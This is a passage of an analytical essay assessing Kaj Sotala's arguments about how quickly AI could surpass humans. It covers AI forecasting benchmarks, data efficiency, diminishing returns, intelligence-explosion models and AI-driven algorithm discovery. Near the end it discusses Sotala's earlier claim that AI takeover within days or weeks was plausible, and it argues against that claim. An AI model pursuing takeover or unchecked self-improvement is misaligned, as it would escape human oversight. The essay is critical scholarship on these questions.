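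A cup is a loose test, since entrants don't all answer the same questions. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer identical questions as teams. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the bots finished 0.26 points per question behind, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. They had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. The scale is logarithmic, and on a yes-or-no question a team is about 20 points behind if it gave the actual outcome a 57 per cent chance when the other team gave it 70. Individual professionals still have a slight edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

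Results on ForecastBench are similar. In October 2025 the leading language model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged the two about level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the wider claim that language models now forecast as well as superforecasters. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, hasn't found language models equal to them in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also objects that the tournament questions are all short-term, which does limit what the results prove.

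*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still an open question how well they handle conditional ones, such as how a particular winner would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This is a more important limit for Sotala's purposes because he defines intelligence as predicting which of one's actions will succeed, and every such prediction is conditional on taking the action.

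Some of the leading systems resemble his proposal. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the bots' tournament in spring 2026, runs several research processes in parallel (news searches, longer investigations, tools that read web pages), then forecasts several times and combines the results. Metaculus reports this description but does not endorse it as the reason the bot won. The AIA Forecaster, which Bridgewater's AIA Labs presented in November 2025, is closer to the proposal. As *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes it, several agents search and forecast, a supervisor agent reconciles their disagreements, and a statistical correction offsets their tendency to hedge towards 50 per cent. As described, though, both systems are more like a well-run team than one mind with many streams, because neither description mentions a common memory that every agent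 updates as it works, or a supervisor that moves effort from one line of research to another.

The elaborate research seems to help. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which each get a summary of the news and a single prompt to describe one way the answer could be "yes" and one way it could be "no". One of them won the bots' tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. Still, Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If so, most of the past year's gain came from better underlying models, and less from how developers organised them.

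### A collective, a faster mind or a better one

De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. If that week is forty hours, the AI works about eighty times as fast. One system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for a single question. People often rely on judgement because they have no time for analysis, so a machine that has the time needs less judgement. On this account, AI forecasters caught up through speed, and the best of them are roughly level with the best people.

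Simply adding more bots helps less. In the spring tournament, the best single bot was 4.5 points behind the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. Including weak forecasters explains much of that gap, but pooling equally good ones has limits too, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. If half the variance in each bot's errors is common to all of them, averaging ten bots reduces the variance to 55 per cent of one bot's, and no number of bots can reduce it below 50 per cent.

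Sotala's streams would divide the work instead of repeating it, and they would share much more than the members of a team do. But given enough time, Flack could investigate the polonium, then Israel's motives, then the Palestinian factions, taking notes as he went. He would reach much the same findings as three streams, because a single mind that does the tasks in turn already has one memory for all of them. So the streams' advantage is speed if they share everything, and numbers if they exchange only finished reports. Bostrom allows that a closely integrated collective might become a quality superintelligence, but by this reasoning shared memory alone would not make it one.

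The main stream, which puts the findings together, is a better candidate for quality. In the Saudi case, the need to pay for social spending was a weaker reason to cut production if cuts would not raise prices, and the size of the reserves determined how long the government could put off that need. The forecast could be wrong even if three streams each got their own part right. A mind that held all the factors together and saw which interactions mattered might reach answers that a person going through the parts would not, even with plenty of time. Notes would help a person remember the parts but not see which of them belong together, and if Unsworth and Engle are right, picking out what is relevant is much of what a good working memory does. AI forecasters have not shown a superhuman ability to do this. De Neufville finds that they still sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would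 make.

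## Learning from less data, and how quickly capability could grow

An AI that could run large simulations would still have to learn what to put in them. Sotala thinks it could learn in less time than people and from fewer observations. The second advantage, *data efficiency*, is measured by how few observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Of the advantages he discusses, it is the closest to his definition of intelligence, and it limits how soon an AI could become superhuman in any field where observations arrive slowly.

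### Fast learners and biological limits

People differ a lot in how much they learn from the same experience. Sotala points to child prodigies, who perform like adult professionals before adolescence despite having had far less time to train. According to a 2013 study by Ruthsatz and colleagues, their skills depend heavily on high IQs, exceptional working memories and close attention to detail.

He also cites McPherson and Renwick's 2001 study of children learning musical instruments. Children who had already played another instrument learned faster, perhaps partly because they could read music without effort and had more working memory free for the new instrument. Some children also made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece. Slower learners seemed not to notice their mistakes, or had forgotten them by the next attempt.

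Only the second difference is clearly about data efficiency, because a child who corrects her mistakes after one attempt learns more from a single performance. The child who has played another instrument has had more practice. Sotala thinks researchers could improve AI's counterparts of memory and attention mostly through theory and in-house experiments, but he doesn't say what those counterparts are, so he doesn't give much of a plan for improving them.

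His argument that there is room above the human level is more developed. The birth canal and the brain's energy use limit how large the brain can be. Neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and larger brains spend a growing share of their volume on wiring. None of these limits depends on how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful exactly at the human level.

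This is a good reason not to treat humans as the ceiling, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Sotala allows that the returns to extra intelligence may have been diminishing all along, and that evolution still favored it because the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Most of the limits he lists also concern size and speed. Faster neurons would let someone think faster, but wouldn't necessarily let them learn from fewer observations.

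### Evidence from gifted children and chimpanzees

Sotala cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth as evidence that more intelligence keeps bringing benefits. The study has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people identified between 1972 and 1997, mostly at around age thirteen from their scores on a college entrance test. Researchers could then compare the top and bottom quarters of people who were all in the top 1 per cent for ability.

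About 1 per cent of the general population earns a doctorate, compared with 20 per cent of the bottom quarter of the gifted group and 32 per cent of the top quarter. The relative gap between the quarters was wider for tenure at a top-fifty American university, which 0.4 per cent of the bottom quarter and 3 per cent of the top quarter achieved. In the bottom quarter 3.8 per cent earned a patent, as did 7.5 per cent of the top quarter and 19 per cent of an even more select group, with ability found in one person in 10,000.

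So differences in ability seem to matter even among people who are all very able. But the study can't show what happens beyond the human range. Tenured posts are also limited, and a slight edge can decide who gets one, so a sevenfold difference in tenure doesn't imply a sevenfold difference in thinking. The highest scorers may also have had more encouragement. Finally, the study counted people's achievements, not the observations they needed to reach them.

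Sotala also uses an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out in 2013 that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each equal gain in intelligence required multiplying the hardware, a fourfold increase shouldn't have made humans so much more intelligent. Better algorithms must have helped too, because natural selection can enlarge brains quickly, and if size were enough, evolution would have produced humans sooner. Sotala concludes that fairly limited improvements could make an AI drastically more intelligent.

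The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Four times the size is two doublings, so this is evidence against an exponential law only if the gap between chimpanzees and humans is much more than two steps, and nobody has a unit for measuring them. Much of the gap in achievement also comes from knowledge that humans have passed on over thousands of years. And since the change took evolution millions of years, we can infer little from it about how quickly engineers, or an AI, could find the next improvement.

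### One observation a week

Suppose a doctor is testing treatments that each take a week to work, so she gets one useful observation a week. A doctor who needs 1,000 observations will wait about 19 years, and one who needs 100 will wait about two. Thinking a million times faster won't shorten either wait unless the extra thinking reduces the number of observations needed.

Thinking faster can sometimes reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations of an illness, one of them right, and each week's result contradicts about half of the wrong ones. A learner who checks every explanation against every result will have ruled out nearly all the wrong ones after ten weeks. A slower thinker might have time to check only one explanation against each week's result, moving on when it fails. He will spend an average of two weeks on each wrong explanation and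 go through about 500 of them before he reaches the right one, which takes about 1,000 weeks.

The first learner is a hundred times as data-efficient, but only because she does more computation. The slow thinker could match her by running a thousand times faster, so her advantage is speed. But speed can't get either of them much below ten weeks, because a test with only two possible results can't reliably rule out more than half the possibilities. To learn reliably in three weeks, a mind would need to start with a better idea of which explanations were likely, or use tests with more possible results. Those look more like advantages of quality, although a fast enough thinker might find a better test by considering many bad ones.

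Sotala's own example of learning more from each observation is chess. Students improve most by predicting each move in a grandmaster's game and going back to see what they missed when they get one wrong. This is tiring, so people can do it only for limited periods, but an AI with enough computing power could analyse everything it observed this way. By the earlier reasoning, much of that gain would come from speed.

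Current models need far more data than children do, at least to learn language. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. The models therefore had a few hundred thousand times as much.

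This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A child also sees, touches and gets corrected, and has a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. The child also doesn't have to learn law, medicine and a hundred languages. A trained model can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and for the doctor with weekly results this matters more than how much text the model needed in training. Still, the knowledge of today's models is weak evidence that AI can learn from less data, because they got most of it by reading vastly more than any person could.

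### Can records replace interaction?

Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) discusses whether AI will improve quickly or slowly. By Sotala's account, Hibbard argues that knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that learners can also get feedback from records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. An AI could also study a vast number of games in parallel, while a person can study only one at a time.

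In the preprint, Sotala added that AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year, while Lee had been a professional since 1995, and called this a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed. He left this out of the revised manuscript, and his case is better without it, because AlphaGo learned in less time than Lee but from far more games. Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo, reported in 2016 that they trained one of its networks on positions from 30 million games of self-play. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

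Go also has fixed rules, so a program can simulate it perfectly. Sotala accepts that this isn't true of people. An AI with a mistaken idea of how people behave would make the same mistakes in its simulations, and would need outside data to discover them. He suggests it could test its predictions on recorded behaviour from YouTube, forums and mailing lists. He thinks mathematics and software security need even less contact with the world, while physics would probably need new experiments.

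Language models have since largely borne him out. Developers train them by having them predict the next word of a recorded text, checking the prediction against the real word and adjusting the model. But records show only what followed the actions people took, not what would have followed if they had acted differently. Hospital records might show that patients who took a drug died more often, but only because doctors gave it to the sickest. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know what the drug itself does. The surest way to find out is a trial, which takes as long as the drug takes to work.

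### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI could not improve its predictions very far just by modifying itself. He describes prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

H is a possible explanation and D is the data. P(H), the *prior*, is how likely the explanation seemed before seeing the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the explanation were true, and P(D) is how likely the data are overall. The result, P(H|D), is how likely the explanation is given the data.

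This gives a predictor four ways to improve. It can do the calculation more accurately, until the result is exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but it can't get one by thinking, because the prior is by definition whatever it believes apart from the data. And it can get better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

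The four ways are a useful checklist, but the limits on improvement may be very high. The slow thinker with 1,000 explanations could become a hundred times as data-efficient by getting closer to the full calculation, without new data or a better prior. Real problems usually have far more possible explanations, so real learners have to approximate, and Benthall doesn't estimate how much better their approximations could get. Hardware limits how many steps a machine can take each second, but a better algorithm can reduce how many it needs.

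Benthall's other argument is about how fast intelligence would grow. In Bostrom's model, the rate of growth equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If a system's effort to improve itself rises in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. After ten years, a system that doubled its intelligence every year would be about 1,000 times as intelligent as it was at the start, while one that gained an amount equal to its starting intelligence every year would be 11 times as intelligent. He says this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion, and even the slower system would be formidable if it started at the human level.

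In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) gives evidence that the difficulty does rise. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the process would be only ten times as fast.

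He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The ratings understate the gains in chess and Go because their scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that steadily gains points multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent.

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than Sotala makes, namely that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Sotala's argument requires AI to get well past humans, but not nearly that far. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

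Diminishing returns don't always prevent acceleration, either. Suppose AI does the research, and doubling the research effort makes AI software more than twice as efficient. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI software has probably been improving fast enough for this to happen. If so, systems that fully automated AI development could produce far better systems within months, even on the same hardware. The report treats the fixed supply of computing power as one of two major obstacles.

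In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) suggests a less dramatic way around diminishing returns. An AI could make small improvements at several levels, such as its hardware, its learning and its code, and become mildly superintelligent by combining them. Threefold gains at three levels would multiply to a 27-fold gain if they were independent. They wouldn't be if all three had to wait for the same slow experiments, so the bottleneck argument still applies.

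### Mathematics as a route to better algorithms

Sotala thought an AI might find better algorithms through mathematics, without having to wait for anything in the outside world. The theorem provers of his time could often identify valid steps, but not which ones were worth taking. Mathematicians can choose worthwhile steps partly because they recognise which methods and earlier results are relevant. A system that learned from enough worked proofs might therefore develop superhuman mathematical intuition, and combining it with a theorem prover might make it superhuman at mathematics. It could then write better software for its own hardware.

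The combination turned out to work in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, where a neural network learned which steps to try and the proof checker Lean verified them. In 2024, with the help of a separate geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It is less clear whether AI needs the proof checker, because in 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language.

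These medals don't show that AI can learn mathematics from less experience than people need. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems, far more than any student could attempt. Like AlphaGo's, its skill came largely from practising more than anyone but a very fast learner could, so it is better evidence of speed than of quality.

It is less clear that better mathematics leads to better AI. Much of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, and since 1969 mathematicians have found a series of faster ways to multiply very large ones. Most of these methods have too much overhead for practical use, even though they seem like the kind of advance Sotala had in mind.

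AI has also improved AI software more directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important operation in the Gemini models 23 per cent faster. That shortened their training by only 1 per cent, which fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. This kind of progress also depends on quick tests. A computer can check a formal proof directly, but researchers have to run an experiment to learn whether a new training method works, which can be slow and expensive.

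### How the conclusion changed

At the end of the preprint, Sotala said he had found no practical minimum for how long AI would take to become superhuman, so he thought takeover within "mere days or weeks" remained plausible. But not knowing the minimum isn't evidence that the time would be short. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict such fast growth, and the preprint doesn't meet it.

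Sotala claims less in the revised manuscript. He sees a reasonable chance that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains, and he thinks how quickly this happens depends on how soon better algorithms and hardware become available. Capability could grow very fast if AI could go from roughly human ability to well beyond it by enlarging its simulations and adding streams of attention, without genuinely new ideas.

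This is a better conclusion, but his own arguments give reason to doubt that its condition holds. He says that adding RAM to a simulated brain wouldn't enlarge its working memory, and he accepts that evolution needed better algorithms as well as bigger brains to get from chimpanzees to humans. Both points suggest that enlarging an AI's simulations might take new ideas.

In later writing, Sotala was also doubtful about progress without new ideas. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025), he described language models failing at simple tasks such as a sliding puzzle and noughts and crosses. He took this as evidence that developers would need new breakthroughs to reach AGI, meaning AI with roughly human generality. This claim is about reaching the human level, while the condition in his paper is about going beyond it, so he could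 hold both views. The need for new ideas would also be less of an obstacle if AI could produce them itself, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale.
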